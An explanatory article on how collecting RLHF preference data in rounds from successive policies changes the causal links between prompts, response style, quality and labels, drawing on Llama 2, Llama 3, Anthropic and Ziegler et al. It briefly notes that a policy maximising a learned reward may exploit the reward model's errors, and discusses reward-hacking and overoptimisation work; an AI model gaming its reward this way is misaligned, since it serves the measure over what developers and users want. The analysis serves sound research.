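# How collecting preferences from successive policies changes the causal structure of RLHF data

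## Preference labels, reward models and causal graphs

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements about which of two responses is better. It suits goals such as helpfulness or a fitting tone, which nobody can write down as a formula but people can recognise when they compare two responses. The method became widely known with the release of ChatGPT and is now one part of post-training, the work developers do on a model after it has learned to predict text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it alongside instruction tuning, which teaches a model the question-and-answer format, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. In Lambert's account, RLHF works largely on style and on preferences that are hard to quantify.

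Developers usually repeat the procedure. They collect judgements, train the model on them, and then collect more judgements on the improved model's answers. Each batch of data therefore covers answers from a different version of the model. This matters when using the data to learn what raters respond to. For example, long answers may win because raters like length, or because the long answers in that batch happened to be better.

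### One comparison, from prompt to label

The policy is the language model being trained. For any prompt, it defines a probability distribution over responses, and each response is a sample from that distribution.

Suppose a prompt asks at what temperature water boils on the summit of Mount Everest, and the developer samples two responses. The first correctly answers in one sentence that water boils there at about 70 °C, because the air pressure is roughly a third of that at sea level. The second confidently gives the wrong figure, 85 °C, in four paragraphs with a heading and bullet points on altitude and cooking times. A rater reads both and labels the one they prefer. The prompt, the two responses and the label make up one comparison.

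The two responses differ in style, meaning surface features such as length, formatting and emoji. They also differ in quality, meaning whatever the developer wants the labels to track, which here is correctness. Anyone can compute length from the stored text, but the data doesn't record correctness, and adding it would require someone who knows the answer or looks it up.

A rater who knows some physics will probably choose the short response, but a rater in a hurry may not. Such disagreement is common. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, reports that the labellers who produced the training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The label mechanism is the partly random rule by which raters turn two given responses into a label.

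### From labels to a reward model

A single label says only that one response won. To train a policy, the developer needs a number for every response, including responses that no rater has seen. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that each response has a hidden strength p, greater than zero, and that y beats y′ with probability p/(p + p′). If one writes each strength as p = e^r, then r can be any number, and the formula becomes

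P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)),

where x is the prompt and σ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the difference between the two scores counts. As Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every score changes no probability, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself.

A reward model is a language model whose output layer the developer has replaced with one that returns a single score r. Training adjusts it to make the observed labels as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average over all comparisons of

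loss = −log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser)).

If the reward model currently gives the short response in the Everest pair a score of 1.2 and the long one 0.4, it predicts that σ(1.2 − 0.4), or about 69%, of raters would choose the short response. The loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37, if the rater chose the short response, and −log 0.31, or 1.17, if the rater chose the long one. The gradient on each score is also larger in the second case, because its size equals the probability the model gave to the response the rater rejected, which is 0.69 rather than 0.31. Over many similar pairs, the gradients cancel when raters choose the short response 69% of the time.

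*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this training as logistic regression on reward differences. Like any regression, it gives weight to whatever features help predict the outcome, and it cannot distinguish a feature that influenced the raters from one that was only correlated with such a feature.

### Training the policy on the reward

With the reward model in hand, the developer samples responses from the policy, scores them, and adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Doing only this would be unwise. The learned reward has errors, and as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, a policy that maximises it without restraint may exploit them. The standard recipe therefore deducts a penalty for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, often the model as it stood before this stage:

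R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)].

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the current policy gives to response y, and β sets the weight of the penalty. If the policy is twenty times as likely as the reference to write a response, the logarithm is about 3, and with β at 0.1 the penalty lowers the response's score by 0.3. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own responses is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another.

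*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it stops the policy from producing text too different from what the reward model saw in training. The second reason implies that the reward model's scores are reliable only for responses similar to those that raters compared.

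One round of RLHF consists of collecting comparisons, training a reward model and updating the policy. The InstructGPT paper says that developers can repeat these steps continuously, collecting new comparisons from the current best policy.

### Four variables and their arrows

A causal graph is a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly influences the second. A useful graph of preference data can have just four variables: prompt, style, quality and label. When the data are comparisons, style and quality stand for the differences between the two responses, such as how many more words one has and whether only that response is correct.

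The prompt has an arrow to style and another to quality, since a request for a tutorial draws longer text than a trivia question, and some questions are harder than others. It also has an arrow to the label, because raters want different things from a summary and from an essay. Style and quality each have an arrow to the label. One more link, usually dotted, joins style and quality. It stands for whatever in the writing of a response shapes both at once: a policy that works through a problem step by step produces text that is longer and also more often right. (The policy itself belongs in the graph as a variable, a matter for a later section.)

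Whether a causal graph should include an arrow from style to its end point depends on what the end point represents. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses the true reward as the end point and makes it a function only of attributes such as factuality and relevance, so length and formatting correlate with it but do not cause it. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) also gives such features no influence on the true reward, but draws an arrow from them to the reward that an ordinary reward model learns. In the graph used here, the end point is the label that a human rater gave. Human raters may well like headings, so the graph keeps the arrow, and its strength has to be estimated from the data.

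### Correlation, effect and intervention

Two variables are correlated when knowing one helps to predict the other. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (Schölkopf and von Kügelgen, 2022) adopts the definition that X has a causal effect on Y if there are two values of X such that setting X to one gives a different distribution of Y than setting it to the other. Setting a variable from outside the system is called an intervention. In the causal graph, an intervention deletes every arrow pointing into the variable being set and leaves the rest of the system unchanged. P(Y | X = x) is the distribution of Y among cases in which X happened to be x, while P(Y | do(X = x)) is the distribution of Y when someone sets X to x.

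Schölkopf and von Kügelgen illustrate the difference with two genes whose activity shows the same strong correlation with a bodily trait. A scatter plot looks the same for both genes. Gene A causes the trait, so switching it off reduces the trait. Gene B only shares a cause with the trait, so switching it off has no effect on the trait. The shared cause is a confounder, a variable that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome and so produces a correlation that no intervention on the supposed cause would reproduce.

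Style can be related to the label in the same way as either gene. Sources that shape both style and quality create a backdoor path, which runs from style back to the common source, then through quality to the label. Comparing pairs of equal quality would block this path, but that requires a measure of quality.

A made-up example shows how complete the ambiguity is. Two developers each collect 1,000 comparisons of a long response with a short one. Developer A's raters are indifferent to length. They choose the correct response 80% of the time when only one is correct, and otherwise choose either response with equal probability. Developer B's raters like length, which raises the long response's chance of being chosen by nine percentage points in every kind of pair.

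| Which response is correct | A: pairs | A: long one wins | B: pairs | B: long one wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the long one | 400 | 80% | 250 | 89% |
| Only the short one | 100 | 20% | 250 | 29% |
| Both or neither | 500 | 50% | 500 | 59% |
| All pairs | 1,000 | 59% | 1,000 | 59% |

Without the correctness column, both developers have the same data, in which the longer response wins 590 of 1,000 pairs. A Bradley–Terry model fitted on length alone would give the longer response a 0.36 advantage in both cases, which is the log-odds of 59%. This is the apparent style effect, the coefficient on style when quality is not measured. For developer B it reflects the raters' preference for length, but for developer A it arises because the policy's longer responses are more often correct, so padding the short ones with empty sentences would not win them any more votes.

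A real reward model reads the whole text and can pick up some signs of correctness, which reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulated a case like developer A's, in which a hidden variable affected both content quality and length, but preference depended only on content. The learned reward still gave weight to length, so longer responses scored higher than shorter ones with the same content. Among the features suspected of skewing reward models in practice, length is the best documented. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found that reward scores correlated strongly with it.

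Assigning pairs to raters at random does not separate the effect of a response's style from the effect of its quality. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) treat the prompt and the two responses like the drug in a medical trial, and ask when the labels reveal their effect. One threat they identify is that users often write their own prompts. Medical experts, for example, both get jargon-heavy answers and prefer them. Random assignment removes that threat, but it only protects the estimate of the whole response's effect, which combines style and quality.

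Separating the effects of style and content on human judgement requires an intervention on the text. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave models hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or unsure, then compared the factual errors that crowdworkers reported with those the researchers found themselves. Crowdworkers missed more errors when the tone was assertive. This is better evidence that style affects judgement than the study's 0.68 correlation between rated assertiveness and rated quality, whose causal direction the researchers found hard to determine. However, the intervention changed more than tone. The instruction to sound unsure raised refusals from 3.5% to 24% (the researchers set these aside) and produced shorter answers with fewer claims to get wrong.

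Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) met the same difficulty in *RATE*, where they used a language model to rewrite responses so that only one attribute would change. They measured effects on a reward model's score rather than on human labels. In one test they put typos into film reviews that began with a vowel. A review of this kind scored −7.6, and its rewrite with a consonant at the start scored −5.6, but the rewriter had also corrected the typos, so the two-point difference did not isolate the effect of the opening vowel. When the model rewrote the text again to restore the vowel, the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the first rewrite with the second cancels such side effects, provided that they do not depend on the direction of the change.

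### When a different policy writes the responses

Suppose developer A now replaces the policy but keeps the raters, who are still indifferent to length. The new policy tends to pad weak answers, and in the next 1,000 pairs the long response is the only correct one in 100 and the short response the only correct one in 400. The long response wins 80 + 80 + 250 = 410 times, so the coefficient on length goes from +0.36 to −0.36. The sign reversed even though the causal graph is unchanged and the raters applied the same rule to every pair, because the new policy changed the response distribution, that is, how often each combination of style and quality appears.

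Reber and colleagues produced this pattern on purpose. They took a sentiment classifier for film reviews, whose scores should not depend on length, and resampled the reviews in steps so that long ones were increasingly likely to be positive. The difference in average score between long and short reviews grew with each step, but the effect they estimated through double rewriting stayed near zero.

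A reward model trained on one mixture is also less accurate on another. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar generated labels with a fixed rule that gave truthfulness a weight of one quarter and instruction-following three quarters, and varied only the correlation between the two in the training data. With a training correlation of 0.9, the reward model was right on 67.6% of new pairs from the same mixture and on 57.8% of pairs in which the correlation was negative. Part of that gap has another cause, since a model trained on uncorrelated features also dropped, from 69.3% to 64.5%. That drop probably occurred because negatively correlated features leave the two responses closer in reward. The labeling rule never changed, so the rest of the gap came from the training mixture.

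In these constructed cases, the label rule stayed fixed because the researchers fixed it. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) proposes the general principle that changing one causal mechanism leaves the others unchanged. In RLHF, this would mean that a new policy changes how responses are produced but not how raters judge them. However, raters' standards may shift as they read the policy's responses month after month. It is therefore unclear which relations between prompt, style, quality and label stay the same when a developer replaces the policy that wrote the responses.

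## How preferences are collected in rounds

Meta's Llama 2-Chat models are a practical example of replacing the policy. *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta gathered its comparisons and gives statistics for every batch.

### Llama 2: a new batch every week

For each comparison, an annotator wrote a prompt and two variants of the model answered it. Meta also varied the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is, to make the responses more diverse. The annotator had to pick one response and say whether it was significantly better, better, slightly better or negligibly better, the last of which also covered "unsure".

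Meta collected helpfulness and safety comparisons separately, under different guidelines. For safety, annotators focused on prompts meant to provoke harmful responses, and also recorded which responses were safe. Meta excluded every safety comparison in which the annotator preferred an unsafe response to a safe one. The safety labels therefore reflect Meta's exclusion rule as well as the annotators' judgement.

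Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches. The batches grew from 5,561 comparisons in the first to 249,356 in the last, because Meta kept adding annotators and the existing ones got faster. The last four batches hold 55% of the total, so the pooled data mostly covers responses from late in the project.

As batches of preferences came in, Meta trained better reward models (one for helpfulness, one for safety) and used them to train five successive chat models, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. Until V4 it used only rejection sampling, in which the newest model generated several responses to each prompt, the reward model scored them, and Meta fine-tuned the model on the highest-scoring one. After that, Meta added a stage of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that raises the KL-penalised reward in small steps.

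Details of the training recipe also affect what a new version writes. V3 learned only from V2's responses and was worse than earlier versions at making poems rhyme. Meta then mixed in the best responses from all earlier versions, which fixed the problem. Two developers with identical labels could therefore get different responses in their next batch if they trained differently.

### Why the newest model supplies the responses

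Before training each new version of its model, Meta collected comparisons on the latest version's responses, rather than collecting them all at the start and training against a single reward model. Touvron and colleagues explain that the model's responses change as it improves, and that a reward model's accuracy can quickly degrade on responses unlike those it learned from. They cite earlier research for this rather than a measurement on Llama 2. Researchers call comparisons on-policy data when the responses come from the current policy or a very recent version of it. Lambert notes that the term is also used more loosely, for data from the current family of models.

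Meta also kept the previous version of the policy in use for one more round, so annotators saw responses from both versions. This let Meta check, without extra work, that the new version was no worse, and it made the responses more varied. It also produced cross-version pairs, in which the two responses come from different versions, as opposed to within-version pairs, in which both come from the same version.

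The difference matters for estimating the effect of style. Suppose the new version always writes longer responses than the old one, and is correct on 70% of prompts where the old one is correct on 50%. Assume the two versions' errors are independent, length is unrelated to correctness within each version, and raters don't care about length. As in the earlier example, raters choose the correct response 80% of the time when only one is correct, and otherwise choose at random. The long response is then the only correct one in 35% of cross-version pairs and the short response in 15%, so the long one wins 28% + 3% + 25% = 56% of the time. A regression on length would give an apparent style effect of 0.24, entirely because these pairs compare the old version with one that is both wordier and more often correct.

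### From continuous labelling to batches

The practice of relabelling as the policy changes is older than chatbots. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, while labellers were still at work. Labellers chose the best of four samples, and a schedule fixed how many labels the researchers needed before training episode n (in one episode the policy writes one response and receives one score):

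l(n) = N₀ + (N − N₀) · (1 − (1 − n/2,000,000)²).

N₀ is the number of labels at the start, N is the final number, and training ran for two million episodes. Training paused whenever too few labels had arrived. Halfway through, the last bracket equals 0.75, so three quarters of the labels added after the start came in the first half of training. The researchers fitted the reward model before the first episode and refitted it 19 times, at equal steps in the number of labels, each time using all the labels collected so far.

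The paper also reports results for policies trained "offline", with labels only on text from the original model. On two style tasks, continuing a passage of fiction in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive way, the offline method did about as well as the online one. With 5,000 labels for each method, evaluators split 50–50 on cheerfulness and 52–48 in favour of online collection on descriptiveness. On summarisation, with 60,000 labels for each method, evaluators preferred the online policy for 65% of news articles and 64% of Reddit posts (the paper's introduction gives 71% for the posts).

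Ziegler and colleagues warn that training runs vary considerably and that repeating them with human labellers is expensive. In the same evaluation, the policy trained on 60,000 labels beat one trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time on Reddit posts, which is hard to explain except as noise. The advantage of online collection is somewhat larger than that anomaly and appears on both summarisation tasks, so it is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

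The summarisation policy also learned to copy whole sentences from the source, doing so 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Copying is a surface feature, but here it coincided with accuracy. The researchers found 26 of 30 Reddit summaries and 29 of 30 news summaries accurate, compared with 6 of 30 for the original model on each task. They suspect that some labellers checked only for copying because it was quick. They failed to catch this in time and partly blame continuous collection, because a careless labeller's choices could train the reward model before anyone noticed.

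"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" recommended that later work collect labels in batches and freeze the reward model while the policy trains. This gives the developer time to check the labels. Many comparisons also come from one fixed policy, so each round has a definite response distribution.

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, followed a similar pattern at Anthropic, introducing a new policy roughly every week for about five weeks. Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with a model. At each turn they saw two responses, chose one, and continued the conversation from it. From the second turn onwards, the prompt therefore contains text that a policy wrote and a crowdworker selected.

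Bai and colleagues' helpfulness data fall into three sets. The first has 44,000 comparisons of responses from an initial model without RLHF. The second has 52,000 comparisons of responses selected by rejection sampling, usually the best of 16 according to an early reward model. The third has 22,000 comparisons of responses from the succession of RLHF policies. The researchers had found that reward models became less reliable at high scores, which they attributed to a shortage of high-scoring responses in the data. A policy trained to score highly would supply more of them. But the researchers worried that RLHF narrows the range of responses a policy gives, so they deployed several snapshots at once, from different points in training and different rounds.

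To test whether fresh data helped, Bai and colleagues trained one policy on the 44,000 initial comparisons and another on an equally large mixture, with about 15,000 from each set. All other settings were the same, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture. The amount of data cannot explain this result, but better labels might, because the pool of crowdworkers was not fixed and the researchers expect that its quality improved during the project. The newer comparisons therefore differ from the older ones both in who judged them and in which policy wrote the responses.

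### Llama 3 and direct preference optimisation

Meta kept the general scheme for Llama 3 and ran six rounds. After each round it deployed several models, which differed in their training data and methods, and annotators compared responses from two of them. Some annotators also edited the winning response to improve it, which gave a ranking of three responses. Meta dropped pairs that annotators had rated as nearly equal, both for reward modelling and for training the policy.

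The larger change was in how Meta used the preferences to train the policy. It still trained a reward model and used it to pick the best of 10 to 30 responses per prompt for fine-tuning, but it then applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the preference pairs.

DPO makes use of a result that Ziegler and colleagues also give. For a fixed reward r, the policy that maximises the KL-penalised reward is

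π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β).

Taking logarithms and solving for r gives

r(x, y) = β · log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + a term that depends only on the prompt.

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the last term cancels. The policy's own probabilities can therefore stand in for the reward model's scores:

loss = −log σ(β · log[π(winner | x)/π_ref(winner | x)] − β · log[π(loser | x)/π_ref(loser | x)]).

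Suppose the policy is 20 times as likely as the reference to write the winner and one twentieth as likely to write the loser. The logarithms of these ratios are about 3 and −3. With β at 0.1, the value Meta used, the implied share of raters who would choose the winner is σ(0.6), or about 65%. Training adjusts the policy until these implied percentages fit the labels.

Meta trained each round's reward model on all the preference data it had, but used mainly the latest batches for DPO because they better matched the responses of the policy it was training. The two stages of a round therefore used data with different response distributions. If headings correlate with correctness only in the newest batch, the correlation will be nearly as strong in the DPO data as in that batch, but weaker in the reward model's data because it includes more from earlier rounds.

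Meta also adjusted style directly. In early rounds it noticed too many emoji and exclamation marks in its data and wrote rules to remove or change such examples. It also limited the share of examples with phrases such as "I'm sorry". In later rounds it added instructions on tone and formatting when generating responses for fine-tuning. A change in Llama 3's style from one round to the next may therefore come from these interventions rather than from raters' preferences.

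### Practice in 2025 and 2026

According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, production systems usually go through the RLHF pipeline more than once, and developers keep updating the preference data, evaluation prompts, safety policies and reward models. Lambert observes that, as of 2026, nobody has released an open model together with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect them. The balance between human and AI feedback in the latest models is also unknown, so some of the raters in current data may be language models.

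*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a social chat model at Meta, with new annotation and user data collected after each release. Before training the reward model, the researchers filter preference pairs on features such as the difference in length or number of emoji, to keep the model from relying on them.

Preference data can be collected over several iterations without using several policies. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes eight iterations over preference pairs from public collections. In each iteration, the researchers train a reward model, find where it errs, and select similar pairs for new annotation. The labels and the selection of pairs change, but the responses already exist, so none of them come from a policy trained on the previous iteration's labels.

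### What changes besides the policy

*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes an idealised form of collection in rounds. For each batch t, the developer uses all earlier data to choose two policies, π¹ₜ and π²ₜ. Each of the batch's m comparisons starts with a prompt drawn from a distribution d₀. Each policy generates one response, and a Bradley–Terry model produces the label. Only the policies depend on t, so the prompt distribution and the label mechanism stay the same in every batch.

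Real projects depart from this in several ways. The table lists what developers report, and what the Llama 2 figures show for each batch.

| What changes | What developers report | Llama 2 figures by batch |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Llama 2 annotators began with simple prompts and moved to harder ones; Meta also raised prompt complexity between rounds of Llama 3 | Average length; reward scores, which fall as prompts get harder |
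| Number of turns | Meta deliberately collected more multi-turn conversations for Llama 2 | Average per conversation: 4.4 at first, 3.6 midway, 4.3 at the end |
| Annotators | Meta added annotators, who gained experience; Bai and colleagues did not keep their pool fixed | Number of comparisons, but not of annotators |
| Guidelines and questions | Nie and colleagues kept guidelines mostly constant but revised them after a surge in emoji, and their questions to annotators evolved | Not in the batch table |
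| Pairing of versions | Meta paired different models for Llama 2 and Llama 3; Bai and colleagues used pairs from one model or from two | Not in the batch table |

Because these things change together, a difference between two batches can have several causes. The average response in the Llama 2 data grew from 159 tokens (words or pieces of words) in the first batch to 259 in the last. Touvron and colleagues link the growing length of their examples to collecting more multi-turn conversations. That explains little of the growth in single responses, since conversations had slightly fewer turns in the last batch than in the first. The averages don't show whether the newer policies were wordier or the harder prompts needed longer responses.

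The effects of the raters are just as hard to separate from those of the policy. Meta screened its annotators for Llama 2. One test had 31 questions on grading and ranking responses, and candidates passed if they agreed with Meta's staff on more than 26. Such a test should keep new recruits' standards close to those of earlier ones, but it cannot prevent later drift. Annotators gave more near-ties in later batches, which could reflect closer responses, changed standards or both.

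Knowing how style and quality were correlated in each batch would help separate these causes. The Llama 2 batch table does not report this, and its length figures average over winners and losers, so they do not show whether longer responses won more often. Nie and colleagues come closer by comparing style features between chosen and rejected responses. For each version of their model, they also chart the share of responses with emoji and the share that break the user's instructions. But both shares can rise without the emoji appearing in the responses that break instructions, so calculating a correlation would require both measurements on the same responses. Anthropic has published its helpfulness comparisons, so outsiders can calculate how length correlates with the labels, but they would have to grade the responses to calculate how it correlates with quality.

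## Which parts of the causal graph can change between rounds

Between batches of comparisons, a developer may replace the policy, the prompts, the raters and the guidelines. The graph of prompt, style, quality and label has no nodes for these choices. Adding them shows which arrows each change can affect.

### Published graphs leave out the policy

Researchers have drawn several causal graphs of reward modelling, mostly to explain why reward models pick up features such as length. An early one, in *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), has six variables: a prompt, two responses, a contextual signal, an artifact and a label. The contextual signal, roughly quality, depends on the prompt and the responses, and measures how much better one response meets the prompt's need. The artifact, roughly style, depends only on the responses and covers features such as length, bold type and stock opening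 phrases. The signal has an arrow to the label, and Liu and colleagues treat it as an open question whether the artifact has one too.

Later graphs arrange similar variables differently. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) draws an arrow from the spurious feature to the label because human labels are often biased. The graph in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* runs from the prompt and response to the predicted reward. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) starts further back, with the intention behind the prompt and an artifact such as verbosity, which together produce the response.

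None of these four graphs has a variable for the policy or the round. This matters little when all the data come from one policy, but it hides that some assumptions are about that policy. For instance, Lu and colleagues assume that the artifact is independent of the prompt. This assumption holds for a policy that is equally wordy on every prompt, but not for one that writes long tutorials and answers trivia questions in one line. A training run could turn the first policy into the second without any change in the raters.

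An older diagram, from *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019), does include time, showing reward modelling as a sequence of steps. The feedback at each step depends on what the agent has done so far and on human preferences, and all earlier feedback trains the reward model that scores the next step. But human preferences are a single variable with no time index, so the diagram assumes they never change. It also does not divide behaviour into style and quality.

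### Responses as treatments

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar come closer to including the policy. In their comparison with a medical trial, the treatment is the prompt x together with the responses y and y′. A rater receives this treatment with probability π(x, y, y′), called the propensity, which the policy largely determines. The two responses are usually independent given the prompt, and they may come from different policies.

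Each rater also has a potential outcome L(x; y, y′) for every possible comparison, which is the label they would give if they saw it. The data contain only the labels for comparisons that raters did see. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give three conditions under which these are enough to recover the average potential outcome:

E[L(x; y, y′)] = E[L | X = x, Y = y, Y′ = y′].

The recorded label must be the one the rater would give to that comparison (consistency). The comparison a rater receives must be independent of their potential outcomes (unconfoundedness). Every comparison must have some chance of appearing (positivity, or overlap).

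No dataset can come close to covering all possible texts, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar replace the last condition with a weaker one. They assume that a limited set of latent features captures everything in the texts that affects raters' judgements, and require only that every combination of these features can appear. Even this may fail in practice, because complete answers often need elaboration, so responses that are both complete and succinct are rare. How rare they are depends on the policy, so a developer can gain or lose overlap between rounds.

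One experiment used a version of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons with synthetic labels added, so that each pair had a label for both objectives, and varied how often the type of prompt matched the rater's objective. When the two always matched in the training data, as they do in the original data, three different reward models all scored just under 55% on pairs where they did not match. Accuracy on these pairs rose as the training data included more of them.

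### Three factors in each round's data

Let t be the number of the round and l the label. The distribution of the round's comparisons is then a product of three factors:

P_t(x, y, y′, l) = P_t(x) · P_t(y, y′ | x) · P_t(l | x, y, y′).

This equation holds for any set of variables. It is useful because one causal mechanism can change while the others stay the same. *Why did the distribution change?* (Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues, 2021) builds a general method on this principle, treating each factor as a mechanism.

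The prompt factor P_t(x) depends on who writes the prompts, on their instructions and, in conversations, on the policy that wrote the earlier turns.

The response factor P_t(y, y′ | x) depends on the policy or policies, the sampling temperature and the rule for pairing responses. If the developer shows raters only the best of 16 samples, that selection is also part of this factor.

The label factor P_t(l | x, y, y′) depends on the raters, their guidelines and the question they answer. Deleting comparisons because of their labels also changes it. For Llama 2, Meta excluded comparisons in which the annotator preferred an unsafe response to a safe one. If 10% of annotators would prefer the unsafe response in such a pair, this rule reduces their share of the remaining data to zero, even though their preferences haven't changed.

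Budhathoki and colleagues measure the change between two distributions by their KL divergence, which splits into one term per mechanism. For two rounds of comparisons, the terms measure changes in the prompts, the responses and the labels. Each term is an average over the inputs that occur in the new round. Suppose raters have come to dislike emoji, but the new policy never uses them. The label term is then zero, and it can't detect the change in taste until a later policy uses emoji again.

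Explaining the change in a single statistic is harder. In the earlier example of developer A, the longer response won 59% of comparisons under the old policy and 41% under the new one. Suppose the raters also become more careful and, when only one response is correct, choose it 90% of the time rather than 80%.

| Share of pairs the longer response wins | Raters choose correctly 80% of the time | Raters choose correctly 90% of the time |
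|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 59% | 62% |
| New policy | 41% | 38% |

The share falls from 59% to 38%. If one changes the raters first, the share rises 3 points to 62%, and changing the policy then lowers it by 24. In the opposite order, changing the policy lowers the share 18 points to 41%, and changing the raters lowers it by another 3. Budhathoki and colleagues average over all orders using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory. This attributes the whole fall of 21 points to the policy and nothing to the raters, even though the raters now judge half of all pairs differently. A zero contribution to one statistic is therefore weak evidence that a mechanism has stayed the same. The calculation also requires the 62% and 41% shares, which neither round contains. The developer has to predict them from a model of the labels or ask raters to judge the other round's responses.

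### The graph unrolled over time

In a single copy of the graph, training creates a loop: style affects labels, labels shape the reward model, the reward model shapes the policy, and the policy determines style. Giving each round its own copy of the variables removes the loop, because every arrow then points forward in time. With π_t for the policy and r_t for the reward model of round t, the main path is

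π_t → (y, y′)_t → l_t → r_t → π_{t+1} → (y, y′)_{t+1} → …

Style and quality are features of the responses, so the graph has an arrow from the policy to each. The policy in each round also determines much of the dotted link between them.

Real projects add further arrows to the graph. If the reward model learns from all the data so far, as it did for Llama 3, labels from every earlier round influence r_t. Developers also look at the responses and intervene. For example, Nie and colleagues revised their annotation guidelines after a surge in emoji. This created a path that bypasses the reward model, from the style of one round's responses to the label mechanism of a later round. There may be another such path through the raters if reading many responses changes their standards.

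*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) treats the step from r_t to the next responses as a case of performative prediction, in which a model changes the distribution of its own future data. Each reward model induces its own distribution of responses through the policy trained on it. The paper notes that small changes in the reward model can produce large changes in the policy. Two reward models that score the old responses almost identically may therefore lead to very different data in the next round.

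This feedback takes two forms. In strategic classification, to which the paper likens repeated RLHF, the features adapt to the model while the relation between features and labels stays fixed. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, study the reverse case, where the features stay fixed and their relation to the labels changes. For example, a lender that predicts a default may charge more interest, which makes the same applicant more likely to default. RLHF resembles strategic classification as long as the label mechanism is stable. If raters' standards change with what they read, RLHF has both kinds of feedback.

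In the unrolled graph, the backdoor path style ← version → quality → label confounds comparisons between responses from different policy versions. When both responses come from the same version, the difference between versions cancels out, and only the correlation between style and quality within that version remains.

### Changes in distribution, strength and arrows

A new round can change how often features occur, how strongly they influence the label, or which arrows exist.

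*Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (2025) illustrates the difference between the first two with user data. If activity changes only because more users are young, the age distribution has changed but the relation between age and activity has not. If activity changes while its direct causes stay the same, its mechanism has changed.

Telling these apart requires data on the direct causes, and preference data usually lack a measure of quality. For a given prompt, the relation between style s and the label is

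P_t(l | s) = Σ_q P(l | s, q) · P_t(q | s),

where q is quality and the sum runs over its possible values. Developer A's new policy changed P_t(q | s), the quality that goes with each style, and so the left-hand side, but not the raters' rule P(l | s, q). Someone who has only the labels and the lengths of the responses would see the same pattern if raters had changed their taste in length.

An influence can also become stronger or weaker because the raters' state changes. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that the standard method assumes a stable probability that one response beats another and treats disagreement as noise around it. The paper considers shifts in the rater's state as an alternative explanation for disagreement. The available datasets typically contain only prompts, responses and labels, so researchers can't use them to check this explanation directly.

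The arrows change less often. Budhathoki and colleagues give an example in which X₂ changes from 2X₁ plus noise to X₁³ plus noise. This changes the mechanism but not the graph, because X₁ still influences X₂. An arrow from style to the label disappears only if style makes no difference to any judgement. A developer could remove the arrow from bold type to the label by showing raters plain text. Giving raters a tool that runs the code in a response would add a variable, the test result, with an arrow to the label. Developers make such changes deliberately and can record them, whereas raters' preferences may drift without anyone noticing.

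### Influences that the data cannot reveal

An arrow can also seem to vanish while the influence remains. Suppose the log-odds that the first response wins are

β_q · Δq + β_s · Δs,

where Δq and Δs are the differences in quality and style between the two responses, and the β coefficients measure their influence. If the policy puts headings in every response, Δs for headings is always zero. The data then look the same whatever the value of β_s.

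The loss of information is gradual. Suppose headings add 0.2 to the log-odds, so a response with headings beats an equally good one without them 55% of the time. The standard error of the estimate is roughly 2/√m, where m is the number of pairs in which only one response has headings. If half of 10,000 pairs differ in this way, the standard error is 0.03 and the effect is easy to detect. If the next policy uses headings so consistently that only 1% of pairs differ, the standard error is 0.2, as large as the effect. A developer who analysed only the second round might conclude that raters do not care about headings.

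The same thing happens when style varies but always moves together with quality. Liu and colleagues use the case of perfect correlation to prove that a graph with an arrow from artifact to label cannot always be told apart from a graph without one. If every extra 100 words brings exactly one more correct fact, raters who give each fact a weight of 0.5 and ignore length produce the same labels as raters who give each fact 0.3 and every 100 words 0.2. More data from this policy would not distinguish the two kinds of rater. With a correlation of 0.9, the effects of facts and length can be separated in principle, but the standard errors are about 2.3 times as large as with no correlation.

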